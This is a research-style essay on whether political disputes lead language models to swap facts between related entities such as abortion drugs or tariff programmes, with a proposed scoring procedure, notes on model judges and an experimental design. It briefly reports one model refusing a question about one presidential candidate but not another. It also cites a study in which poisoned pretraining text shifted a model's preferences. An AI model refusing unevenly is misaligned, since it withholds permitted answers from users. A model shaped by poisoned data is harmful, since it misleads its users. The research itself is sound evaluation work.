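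A raw count would be misleading, because two common names will sometimes appear in the same document by chance. If A appears in n<sub>A</sub> of N documents and B in n<sub>B</sub>, about n<sub>A</sub> × n<sub>B</sub> ÷ N documents would contain both by chance. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one drug appears in 1,000 of a million documents and another in 2,000, so that about two documents would contain both by chance. If 400 do, the drugs appear together 200 times as often as expected, and researchers could compare that ratio with the one for two uncontested drugs.

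### Five rival explanations

Each of the other likely causes predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Cause | Errors it predicts | What salience predicts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | Facts about the more common entity appear in answers about the rarer one | More swaps in contested pairs than in equally common uncontested pairs |
| Similar names | Swaps between names that share letters or endings | Swaps between contested entities with unlike names, such as ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine |
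| Turnover of facts | The previous officeholder or rule, mostly after a recent change | Swaps between entities that haven't changed |
| False claims in the training text | The mix-ups that people make in writing, in the same direction | Swaps that nobody has made in writing |
| Safety training | Nearly identical cautious answers about different sensitive entities | Swaps that are already present before safety training |

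**Frequency** has the best experimental support. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times larger, but the training text mentions France about three times as often. Early in training, small models chose the more common country. They then tended to choose whichever country came first, or whichever came last, in the question. They learned to compare the areas only if their training text included enough worked comparisons.

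When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country appeared, the early preference for common countries became much weaker, so the uneven frequencies must have caused much of it. Some of the bias lasted until late in training, when the small models were still more accurate if the right answer was the more common country.

OLMo-2 32B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, started the same way. At the earliest checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including those about films and universities. This shows that a model can favour the wrong entity without any political dispute, but it doesn't measure substitution, because the models only had to choose between two names in the question.

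Similar names clearly matter for some drugs, but most of the contested pairs have unlike names. DACA and DAPA, which differ by one letter, would be a better test. A researcher could also use an alias, such as Mifeprex for mifepristone. If a swap with ulipristal then disappeared, the shared letters would be a likely cause of the original swap, although the alias is also rarer and appears in different contexts.

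Turnover is the best-documented cause among politicians, and it affects chief executives too. The rewording test from Kim and colleagues can help separate it from salience. If a model's training text ended before a new minister took office, no rewording should produce the new name, but if the model knows two contested drugs and mixes them up, some wordings should produce the right answer. The test doesn't work for every outdated answer, because a model may have learned the new name and still favour the old one. Kim and colleagues also found that existing methods for reducing false answers worked far better on errors that rewording could correct.

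False claims in the training text are also a political cause, but a model can copy them without having similar vectors for the two entities. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that claims in the training text could shift which of two rival companies a small model favoured. Whether ordinary political falsehoods cause swaps in commercial models is untested. The levonorgestrel example can't show whether they do, because either salience or copied claims could lead a model to give the drug mifepristone's properties. A better test would use two contested entities that people rarely confuse, and would start with a search of an open training set for the false claim.

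Safety training can make answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Each version answered each of 200 questions ten times. The ten answers fell into an average of 9.3 groups of similar wording before this training and 3.6 after it. All ten fell into a single group for 1% of questions before and 28.5% after. The grouping compared pairs of neighbouring words, so the wording became more uniform, but the content did not necessarily do so.

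Models may treat political questions more uniformly than other questions. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) found that a user's emotional tone changed GPT-4's answers to everyday questions, but its answers about justice, policy and drugs stayed neutral. Safety training could also explain the exaggerated warnings about self-managed abortion that McMahon and McMahon recorded. But refusals can differ between entities on the same topic. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how voters viewed the 2024 US presidential candidates, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump.

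A specific stock reply could be a substitution, though a general warning isn't. If safety training taught a chatbot a standard answer about mifepristone, the chatbot might also give it when asked about emergency contraception. That swap would appear in the chatbot but not in the same model before safety training. Nobody seems to have compared the two for such swaps.

### The main objection: more text should mean better knowledge

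Disputes lead people to write more about a subject, and models generally store more information about subjects that are written about more. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tested how well a simple formula could turn the vector for a subject, such as a country, into the vector for a fact about it, such as its largest city. In OLMo models, the formula worked better when the subject and the answer appeared together more often in the training text (a correlation of 0.82). The correlation with the subject's own frequency was weaker (0.66). A famous contested drug should therefore be harder to confuse with another, which would match Hu and colleagues' finding that models were often better at ruling out famous scientists.

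Whether political salience drives the swaps depends on what the extra coverage contains. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaMA and Gemma models further trained on facts written as a narrative could answer simple questions but did poorly on multiple-choice questions, reversed questions and questions that required reasoning. The models had mostly learned which words go together. Political coverage might have a similar effect if thousands of articles connect mifepristone with courts and senators but few explain how it works.

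Even useful text can increase swaps if most of it is about one entity. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Before the dispute | After the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of drug A | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Mentions of drug B | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ratio of A to B | 2:1 | 20:1 |

The model has ten times as much text about B as before, so it should know B better. But A's lead over B has also grown tenfold, and under the overshadowing law that makes A's facts more likely to displace B's. Answers about A would improve, so the objection would still hold for A, but answers about B could contain more of A's facts. The model would then be swapping the less covered entity for the more covered one.

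A study by He and colleagues found a related asymmetry. OLMo-2 13B accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Across four relations of this kind, OLMo-2 32B recognised a fact more readily when the sentence started with the more common entity. The difference was not statistically significant when both entities had more than 100,000 mentions in Dolma. Because these were yes-or-no questions, the result doesn't show that models replace one name with the other, but it fits the idea that the gap in coverage between two names matters more than their total coverage.

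If political salience drives the swaps, models are less likely to swap out the entity at the centre of a dispute than a lesser-known related one. In the abortion debate, the drug at greater risk could be ulipristal, which presumably gets far less coverage than mifepristone. A study limited to questions about the most famous contested entities could miss most of the swaps.

### Politicians' names change judgements, but that isn't a swap

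The largest experiments on contested names don't measure swaps. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from political news. Seven models then judged, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the politician. The right answer is the same whichever name is inserted, as in the sentence saying that the politician "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict".

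They measured how much the answers changed with the name:

inconsistency = average over all sentences of (−Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p)

For each sentence, p is the share of names that get a given label. If every name gets the same label, the inconsistency is 0. If 90% of the names get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", the inconsistency is about 0.47.

All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. The models tended to be more positive about left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative about right-wing and far-right ones. These differences largely disappeared when the researchers used invented names that matched the politicians' gender, birth year and country. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political associations were the main cause. Fame alone wouldn't explain why the judgements followed the political spectrum, although using invented names also removed any effect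 of fame.

Changed judgements show that a model is sensitive to the politician's name, but they don't meet the two-part test for substitution. If a model rates the same sentence as positive about Joe Biden and negative about Donald Trump, it hasn't stated a fact about Biden that is true only of someone else. The different ratings also show that the model distinguished the two names. A model that completely confused two politicians would rate sentences about them identically, so this measure would make it look more consistent.

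The researchers also compared politicians by the judgements each received. Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz had a similarity of 0.92, Biden and Harris 0.90, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Jeremy Corbyn 0.89. The sentences were the same for everyone and largely determined the sentiment, so even unrelated politicians would probably have fairly high scores. If the scores did reflect closeness inside the model, swaps should mostly happen between allies. Under the salience hypothesis, swaps should also happen between opponents who appear in the same articles.

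In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) extended the approach to 1.9 billion data points. They tested 16 open models in three languages on 984 politicians, the world's countries and 1,200 companies. The twelve tasks included detecting misconduct, judging financial risk and rating product quality. Each entity's score is the number of standard deviations by which the models' judgements of it differed from their average for the same sentences.

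Donald Trump had the most negative score of any politician (−0.87) and Jacinda Ardern the most positive (+0.55). But Coca-Cola scored +0.64 and Toyota +0.57, so a name can affect judgements this much without being central to a political dispute. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, showed smaller biases in the same direction. This fits the idea that later training makes answers more uniform without removing the underlying associations.

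One example from Elbouanani and colleagues comes closer to a swap. A model is given a sentence saying that conditions got worse after weeks of blocked aid deliveries, and it rates the situation as less urgent if the country is Sweden than if it is Sudan. The model would be relying on Sweden's reputation instead of the sentence, but its answer would still be about Sweden. Elbouanani and colleagues tested only classification tasks and warn against applying the results to open-ended answers, where most substitutions would appear.

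### Which causes fit the known swaps?

Political salience is not needed to explain any of the clearest documented swaps. Similar names can explain why OLMo mixed up antazoline and naphazoline. Turnover in office can explain why Bing Chat named Volker Bouffier, and a web page about staff elections can explain Copilot's advice on contesting a European election.

The false advice on voter ID in Scotland fits the salience hypothesis best, because voter ID is politically disputed and the rules for UK and Scottish Parliament elections use mostly the same words. But official pages explain both sets of rules together to tell people how to vote, and would do so even if voter ID were not disputed.

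Evidence supports frequency, similar names and turnover as causes of wrong-entity answers, though the best evidence for frequency comes from small models. False claims and safety training are plausible causes, but no study has traced a swap between contested entities to either. Political salience could cause swaps indirectly, but only the separate steps of that route have support, not the route as a whole. Its direct effect is untested. The lack of known cases is weak evidence against a direct effect, because the researchers who documented these swaps weren't looking for an effect of political dispute.

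## How can a swap be recognised in an answer?

Researchers and journalists found most of the swaps described so far because they happened to notice that a wrong answer fitted another person, drug or law. Counting swaps requires a procedure that leads two people to give the same answer the same label. Researchers have separately tested the parts of the procedure below, but nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole.

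### A scoring procedure

Before putting any questions to a model, the scorers list the asked-about entity's *neighbours*, the other entities that a model might confuse it with, and write a fact sheet for each. They then fix the list, because a scorer who can add neighbours after reading an answer will nearly always find one that fits. For each answer, they:

1. split the answer into claims that each state one fact
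2. check each claim against the asked-about entity's fact sheet, which includes facts that used to be true of it
3. check each false claim against every neighbour's fact sheet, unless the claim used to be true of the asked-about entity
4. give the answer the first label in this table that applies

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer makes no claim in reply to the question |
| Name swap | A false claim fits a neighbour, and the answer names that neighbour as the thing asked about |
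| Property transfer | A false claim fits a neighbour, but the answer keeps the right name |
| Other error | The answer has false claims, but none fits a neighbour |
| Correct | The answer has no false claims |

The old facts in step 2, like Feng's check of earlier Medicaid limits, keep a scorer from mistaking an outdated answer for a swap with a neighbour. A previous officeholder still counts as a neighbour. Scorers should count refusals separately, because a model that refuses half of the questions about a contested drug has fewer chances to make a swap.

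In step 1, the scorers should also note which part of a claim is wrong. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a false claim that the police ordered Amazon to cease operations. If the scorers only mark it "inconsistent", readers can't tell whether the mistake is the company, the police or the order.

Step 2 ties every claim to one entity, which common fact-checking methods don't do. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows how this can fail. A small Llama model generated a biography of Dick Hanley, an Olympic swimmer born in 1936, that gave his year of death as 1970. The swimmer died in 2022, and a football coach with the same name died in 1970. Every claim had support somewhere on Wikipedia, so the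 biography scored 100%.

The proposed remedy, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the person who best fits the group and checks all the claims against that person. This lowered the score of a biography that merged three men called John Hemming from 100% to 71%. But a biography entirely about the football coach would still score 100%, even if the user had asked about the swimmer. To detect swaps, a scorer has to check the claims against the person in the question rather than the person who best fits the answer.

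### A contested pair, worked through

In 2025, Donald Trump imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico over fentanyl trafficking, and on 2 April he announced a separate set of "reciprocal" tariffs. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to chatbot errors that the EBU and BBC published with their study, contains enough facts to tell them apart:

| | Tariffs over fentanyl | Reciprocal tariffs |
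|---|---|---|
| Who imposed them | Donald Trump | Donald Trump |
| Reason the White House gave | Canada and Mexico had failed to act on fentanyl trafficking | Trading partners had tariffs and other barriers of their own |
| Stock market swings of April 2025 | Not the main cause | Main cause |

A question about who imposed the tariffs can't reveal a swap, because the right answer is the same for both sets of tariffs. Test questions have to be about attributes on which the two entities differ, such as those in the other two rows. For contested entities, the fact sheet should also include only what both camps accept. Everyone can agree on what reason the White House gave for the reciprocal tariffs, but several economists have rejected its account of how it calculated them.

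Suppose someone asks why Trump imposed the fentanyl tariffs on Canada and Mexico and how they affected the stock market. An invented answer makes four claims:

- Trump imposed them. This is true, but it would also be true of the reciprocal tariffs.
- The White House said that they matched what the two countries charge on American goods. This is false, and it fits the reciprocal tariffs.
- They were the main cause of the market swings in April 2025. This is also false and fits the reciprocal tariffs.
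- They applied to goods containing fentanyl. This is false of both.

The answer counts as property transfer because it keeps the right name and makes at least one false claim that fits the neighbour. If the fourth claim had been the only false one, the answer would have counted as an "other error".

The last two claims are based on real answers in the toolkit. Gemini said the tariffs covered "fentanyl-related items". ChatGPT blamed the April swings on the escalating tariffs, which the evaluator from Radio-Canada took to mean the dispute with Canada and Mexico. But the question asked whether Trump was starting a trade war and didn't specify either set of tariffs, so ChatGPT's answer wouldn't count as a swap under this procedure. Test questions should therefore name one entity clearly.

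### Why existing categories miss swaps

The toolkit sorts errors by what an editor would need to fix, and errors that resemble swaps end up in many different places:

| Chatbot's claim | What it fits | Toolkit's category |
|---|---|---|
| Francis is the pope | The previous pope | Out-of-date information |
| Zelensky called the minerals deal "balanced and fair" | Yulia Svyrydenko | Speaker attribution |
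| The escalating tariffs caused the April market crash | The reciprocal tariffs | Causal relations |
| The UK and Europe have had only seven cases of bird flu | The UK alone | Scope or generalisation |

The category for misrepresented "entities and relations" includes errors that aren't swaps and misses some that are. In one of its two examples, Perplexity claimed that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, ignoring his four years as prime minister. That error doesn't involve another person. The categories overlap, so adding their counts wouldn't give a total. No category records which other entity a false claim would fit.

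The category's other example shows why scorers need strict rules. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, ChatGPT said that the *Persian* Gulf was becoming the "American Gulf". The answer clearly names the wrong gulf, but nobody was giving the Persian Gulf that name, so the procedure counts this as an "other error" unless another claim in the answer is true of the Persian Gulf.

Older academic schemes have similar gaps. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes one in which "entity error" covers both wrong entities and right entities with wrong attributes, so it can't separate name swaps from property transfers. *Factual or Contextual?* (Goyal, Nenkova and Daumé, 2023) more usefully separates two kinds of error in descriptions of entities: factual errors, which are untrue of the entity, and contextual errors, which don't suit the surrounding text. For example,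 calling Arnold Schwarzenegger a bodybuilder in an article about California's budget is accurate but out of place.

A property transfer is a factual error that often suits the context very well, because a rival drug or senator belongs in the same article. A plausible invention can suit it equally well, so someone still has to tell them apart by looking for an entity that matches the false description.

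### Matches that happen by chance

The more neighbours there are on the list, the more likely it is that a false claim will fit one of them by accident. If a claim has a 5% chance of fitting any one neighbour, and the chances are independent, the probability that it fits at least one of k neighbours is

1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>

That is 5% for one neighbour, 40% for ten and 79% for thirty, so a long list of neighbours can make almost any error look like a swap.

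To account for coincidental matches, scorers can compare the suspected substitute with *decoys*, which are other entities equally similar to the one asked about. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 24 out of 300 answers about the fentanyl tariffs contain a false claim that fits the reciprocal tariffs. The scorers check the same answers against four decoys, such as the US tariffs on steel and on cars, and find 6, 8, 9 and 13 matches, an average of 9. Coincidence would therefore explain about 9 of the 24 matches, and the remaining 15 give an estimated substitution rate of 5% instead of 8%. If the decoys had averaged 22 matches, there would be little evidence of a swap. The estimate may be too low, because the model might sometimes really confuse the fentanyl tariffs with a decoy.

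Decoys are hard to match well. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used them to test whether models notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. A model could do well by objecting to any old standard with a newer one beside it, so the decoys were old standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. After the experiment, the researchers found that where the titles were nearly identical, a replacement's summary closely resembled the old one's (a median similarity of 0.80), but an amendment's summary didn't (0.17). The models might have been reacting to that resemblance.

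Fact sheets of different lengths can distort the detection of swaps. A neighbour with 40 recorded facts will match more false claims by accident than a decoy with ten. Common values cause the same problem, since a wrong tariff rate of 25% will fit more entities than one of 17%.

### Can a language model do the scoring?

Scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a second language model as a *judge*. But a judge trained on similar text may make the same mistake as the model it grades. If both models wrongly link levonorgestrel with blocking progesterone, the judge will mark that claim correct.

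Giving the judge the fact sheet should help, since judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). But judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether 13 judges still followed them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. All the judges compared did worse when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.

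Those references were deliberately false, whereas a good fact sheet is true. A judge's memory will therefore contradict the fact sheet only where the judge is mistaken, which includes every case where it shares the answering model's confusion. GPT-5's result suggests that newer judges mostly follow the reference even when it contradicts their memory. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may still have the problem, though its own check of a judge used GPT-4o and only 50 examples.

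Gaps in a fact sheet can also mislead a judge. In one part of the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the judges saw both standards and a record that wrongly listed the old one as still in force because its replacement's entry was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations from the documents alone but only one with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches but also brought back false alarms. A judge could similarly miss a swap if the neighbour's fact sheet omits the detail that matches the false claim.

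Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from small open models provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

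A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much this matters. If two judges have error rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of items that both get wrong is

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items, both would be wrong on 0.6% of items if their errors were independent, and on 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Choosing judges from different model families did little to reduce shared errors in the open models that Gorbett and colleagues tested. In one comparison, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

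They also propose a check that needs no correct answers. The judge assesses a claim and its opposite separately, and if it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. But a judge that has thoroughly confused two drugs would still pass, because its errors would be consistent. For example, it would wrongly accept that levonorgestrel blocks progesterone and wrongly reject the opposite.

### Checking the judge by hand

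People therefore have to score a sample of the answers themselves. At least two should do so separately, to find out whether the procedure gives consistent labels. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when swaps are rare. Suppose two scorers each find ten swaps in 100 answers but agree on only five of them. They give the same verdict on 90 answers, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

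Agreement between model judges and people varies widely. For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three annotators checked GPT-5.6 Sol's grading of four models' answers, and kappa was between 0.82 and 0.88. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 and the human raters had a kappa of only 0.14 on whether answers were correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, gives a median of 0.78 across ten studies, but it describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.78 on unaltered medical concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. A swap is more like an altered concept, so a good average for medical judging is weak evidence that a judge will recognise swaps.

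The hand-scored sample can also be used to correct the judge's count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula, which for swaps becomes

corrected rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of real swaps that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of other answers that it leaves unflagged. If the judge flags 12% of answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected swap rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. With a specificity of 90%, the corrected rate would be 2.9%. When swaps are rare, a small change in specificity changes the corrected rate a lot, so most of the hand-scoring should go to answers that aren't swaps. Even with 200 such answers and 50 real swaps in the hand-scored sample, the 95% confidence interval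 around 9.3% would run from roughly 5% to 13%.

The correction can fail if researchers reuse one hand-scored sample for different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model and 0.09 when grading another. Such differences can make a corrected comparison favour the wrong model with high confidence. The same could happen with contested and uncontested pairs. If the judge shares the answering model's confusion about abortion drugs but not about painkillers, it will miss more swaps in the contested pair. A sample of painkiller answers wouldn't reveal this, so each group of pairs needs its own hand-scored sample.

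The sample should be random, and the scorers shouldn't know which condition an answer comes from. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with a constructed example in which a judge favoured long answers. The judge's scores agreed closely with human ones overall (a correlation-type measure of 0.83), yet correcting for the bias changed the conclusion about a new feature from no measurable effect to an improvement. Scorers will inevitably know that mifepristone is contested, but they needn't know which model wrote an answer, or which listed entities are suspected substitutes and which are decoys.

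## What experiment would isolate political salience?

Measuring how often a model swaps contested entities can't by itself show that the dispute causes the swaps. A large difference in how often the two names appear, similar names or shared news coverage might produce the same rate for uncontested entities. The experiment therefore needs control pairs of uncontested entities, matched on these factors. Researchers have already used most of the experiment's parts in other studies.

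### Finding the pairs

Propranolol and sumatriptan could serve as a control pair for levonorgestrel and mifepristone. Levonorgestrel prevents a pregnancy and mifepristone ends one, much as propranolol prevents migraines and sumatriptan treats one that has already begun. The two names in each pair are also dissimilar, and migraine drugs aren't a political issue. DACA and DAPA need a control pair with nearly identical names, such as SSI and SSDI, two US benefits for disabled people.

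These are guesses, and researchers shouldn't choose the final pairs by eye. They could start with several thousand uncontested pairs, measure each on the properties below, and have a program find the closest match for each contested pair. They would have to drop any contested pair without a close match. This would probably exclude the most famous politicians, since it is hard to find an uncontested politician who gets as much coverage as Donald Trump. The results would apply only to the pairs that remained.

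The contested pairs also shouldn't come from a list of known chatbot mistakes, because that would guarantee a high substitution rate. Elbouanani and colleagues chose their 984 politicians by how often a large news collection mentioned them, then looked up their ideology in public databases. A similar procedure would work here if it also drew on lists of drugs, laws and agencies.

### Measuring frequency and similarity

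Pairs should match on the ratio between the two entities' frequencies, since knowledge overshadowing depends on it, and on how common the entities are overall. Counting names is not enough, because "Buffalo" can mean a city or a football team, and a text may refer to the team only as "the Bills" or "the team". "Plan B" would cause the same problem. *LMEnt* handles this by linking each mention in its training text to a particular entity. More than 97% of the passages its searches found mentioned the right entity, while for searches by name string the share fell as low as 27%. However, *LMEnt* covers only Wikipedia, and its models have at most a billion parameters.

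**Co-occurrence.** The useful figure is the number of documents that mention both entities, divided by the number expected by chance.

Researchers could measure how similar drug names are with POCA (Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis), FDA software that scores how alike two names look and sound. *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* (Karet, 2023) used it on pairs that pharmacists are known to confuse. For laws and people, researchers could count how many letters they would have to change to turn one name into the other.

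A program can measure how similar two entities are in meaning by turning a short description of each into a vector and comparing the vectors. The descriptions should leave out the names and the politics. Otherwise, two drugs would seem alike only because senators argue about both, and matching on that similarity would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

Facts that have changed recently should be left for a separate study, because a new officeholder or voting rule brings its own errors.

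### Measuring contestedness

*Contestedness* is how strongly political camps disagree about an entity. Researchers have to measure it separately from fame, or they will only rediscover the effect of frequency.

Surveys are the most direct measure. KFF's 2026 figures on a nationwide mifepristone ban, for example, imply that support was at least 33 percentage points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. But pollsters rarely ask about ulipristal or a junior minister, so most entities need a measure based on text.

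Robinette, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Frankly Speaking*, show how to measure differences in how two parties use a word, and how that measure can mislead. They collected 10,420 email newsletters about elections from members of the US Congress. For each year, they trained one set of word vectors on the Democrats' newsletters and another on the Republicans'. They then aligned the two sets and measured the distance between the parties' vectors for each word. Even a word that both parties use identically will show some distance, because the two sets come from different text. They therefore ranked each election term's distance against those of the 100 words closest to it in frequency.

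Most election terms diverged no more between the parties than ordinary words did. "Certification" rose from the 18th percentile in its first three years to the 72nd in its last three, but "election" never got above the 50th. Without ordinary words for comparison, researchers could easily mistake sampling noise for political disagreement. The measure can also miss a dispute, as it did with "election." By 2024, the words most closely associated with that term differed sharply between the parties, with access and administration on one side and citizenship checks on the other. The method also needs at least five mentions per party per year, which many obscure drugs and officials wouldn't get in newsletters.

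Another approach is to measure how easily someone could guess a text's political source from a phrase in it. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) tested such a measure on 224 cable news segments and found a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings of partisanship. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) counted partisan terms in a million news articles and found a similar correlation (0.80) with published ratings of the outlets' bias. Both measures rate segments or outlets, so researchers would have to adapt them to the sentences around an entity's name.

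These methods assume two camps. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) instead uses a language model to find the politicians and parties named in a speech and score how the speaker evaluates each one. This works with any number of parties, but the final index leaves out government bodies and foreign politicians. Using a language model to measure contestedness could also be circular, because a model that mixes up two drugs might attribute the dispute about one to both.

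A survey and a text measure have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both where possible and check that they rank the entities similarly.

### Asking the questions

The questions for a pair should be identical except for the name. Feng did this with Medicaid limits. Feng also fixed the prompt, the correct answers, the scoring rules and the main analyses before collecting the reported data. Fixing these in advance matters even more for a political subject, where readers may suspect researchers of choosing the analysis that suits them.

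Each pair needs questions about both A and B. Models recognise a fact more readily when the more common entity comes first (He et al.), so asking about only one entity could miss most of a pair's swaps. The question shouldn't name the other entity, because that would give the model a substitute that an ordinary user's question wouldn't.

The experiment needs several phrasings because one may trigger a swap when another does not. Feng used only one. Even a strong effect can be inconsistent. When *What's in a Name?* attached ten invented beginnings to each standard drug ending, few endings made the two models tested treat all ten names as real drugs of the expected type.

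Finally, researchers should ask every question both with and without web search. The answers without search test whether training on a dispute causes swaps. The answers with search show what chatbot users would get, including errors from misleading pages. Because search results change, researchers should ask about a contested pair and its control on the same day and save the pages the chatbot cites.

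Two directions, five phrasings and two search settings make 20 answers per pair.

Counting only swaps that recur can distort comparisons between models. Feng counted 25 swaps for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that appeared in both repeats. Counting swaps that appeared in at least one repeat gave totals of 34 and 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT ran on a setting that reduces random variation, while Claude's setting couldn't be changed. It is better to count every answer and account for the repeats in the statistical analysis.

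### Three numbers to report

Researchers should report three figures based on the rates r(A→B) and r(B→A) after subtracting coincidental matches, where A is the less common entity in the pair.

- Substitution rate of the pair = [r(A→B) + r(B→A)] ÷ 2
- Asymmetry = r(A→B) − r(B→A)
- Excess = substitution rate of the contested pair − substitution rate of its control pair

Here is an example with invented averages:

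| | r(A→B) | r(B→A) | Substitution rate | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested pairs | 9% | 3% | 6% | 6 points |
| Control pairs | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4 points |

In both groups, most swaps replace the less common entity with the more common one, as expected from frequency. Political salience might explain the excess of two percentage points.

Researchers should report the substitution rate both as a percentage of all responses and as a percentage of responses that aren't refusals. If a chatbot refuses a quarter of the questions about contested entities, a rate of 6% of all responses is 8% of those that aren't refusals.

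The excess also depends on how closely the controls match. Fully matched controls leave only the direct effect of the dispute. To detect an indirect effect through extra coverage, researchers need another set of controls, matched only on similarity of name and meaning:

| Excess over partly matched controls | Excess over fully matched controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The dispute has a direct effect |
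| Yes | No | The extra coverage causes the swaps, whether or not the dispute caused the coverage |
| No | No | The dispute has little effect, or the study was too small to find it |

### The regression

Matching is never exact, so a regression should adjust for the differences that remain. For a question about A, let p be the probability that the answer contains a fact about B:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>C + β<sub>2</sub>D + β<sub>3</sub>F + β<sub>4</sub>G + β<sub>5</sub>K + β<sub>6</sub>N + β<sub>7</sub>M + β<sub>8</sub>S + β<sub>9</sub>(C × S) + u + v

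| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Average contestedness of the two entities |
| D | Contestedness of B minus that of A |
| F | log(frequency of B ÷ frequency of A) |
| G | log(frequency of A) |
| K | log(co-occurrence ÷ co-occurrence expected by chance) |
| N, M | Similarity of name and similarity of meaning |
| S | 1 with search on, 0 with search off |
| u, v | Adjustments for the particular pair and the particular phrasing |

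The coefficient of interest is β<sub>1</sub>, which measures whether models swap contested pairs more often than uncontested ones when search is off and everything else in the table is equal. If C is 0 for a typical control pair and 1 for a typical contested pair, swap rates of 4% and 6% correspond to a β<sub>1</sub> of about 0.43, or odds about 1.5 times as high. With search on, the effect is β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>9</sub>. A positive β<sub>2</sub> would mean that models tend to swap in the more contested entity, as when facts about mifepristone appear in answers about levonorgestrel.

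Chan and colleagues used a simpler regression of this kind to find out why models chose one country over another. They removed one predictor at a time and measured how much worse the regression predicted the models' choices. The same check would show whether contestedness improves the predictions of a regression that already includes frequency and similarity.

The biggest threat to the estimate of β<sub>1</sub> is a poor measure of frequency. If researchers use Wikipedia page views, and these understate how often contested drugs appear in the training text, the regression would attribute to contestedness swaps that frequency caused. The main test should therefore use an open model such as OLMo, because anyone can count how often a term appears in its training text. Researchers could then test commercial models to check whether the result holds for the chatbots people use.

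### Why more pairs matter more than more answers

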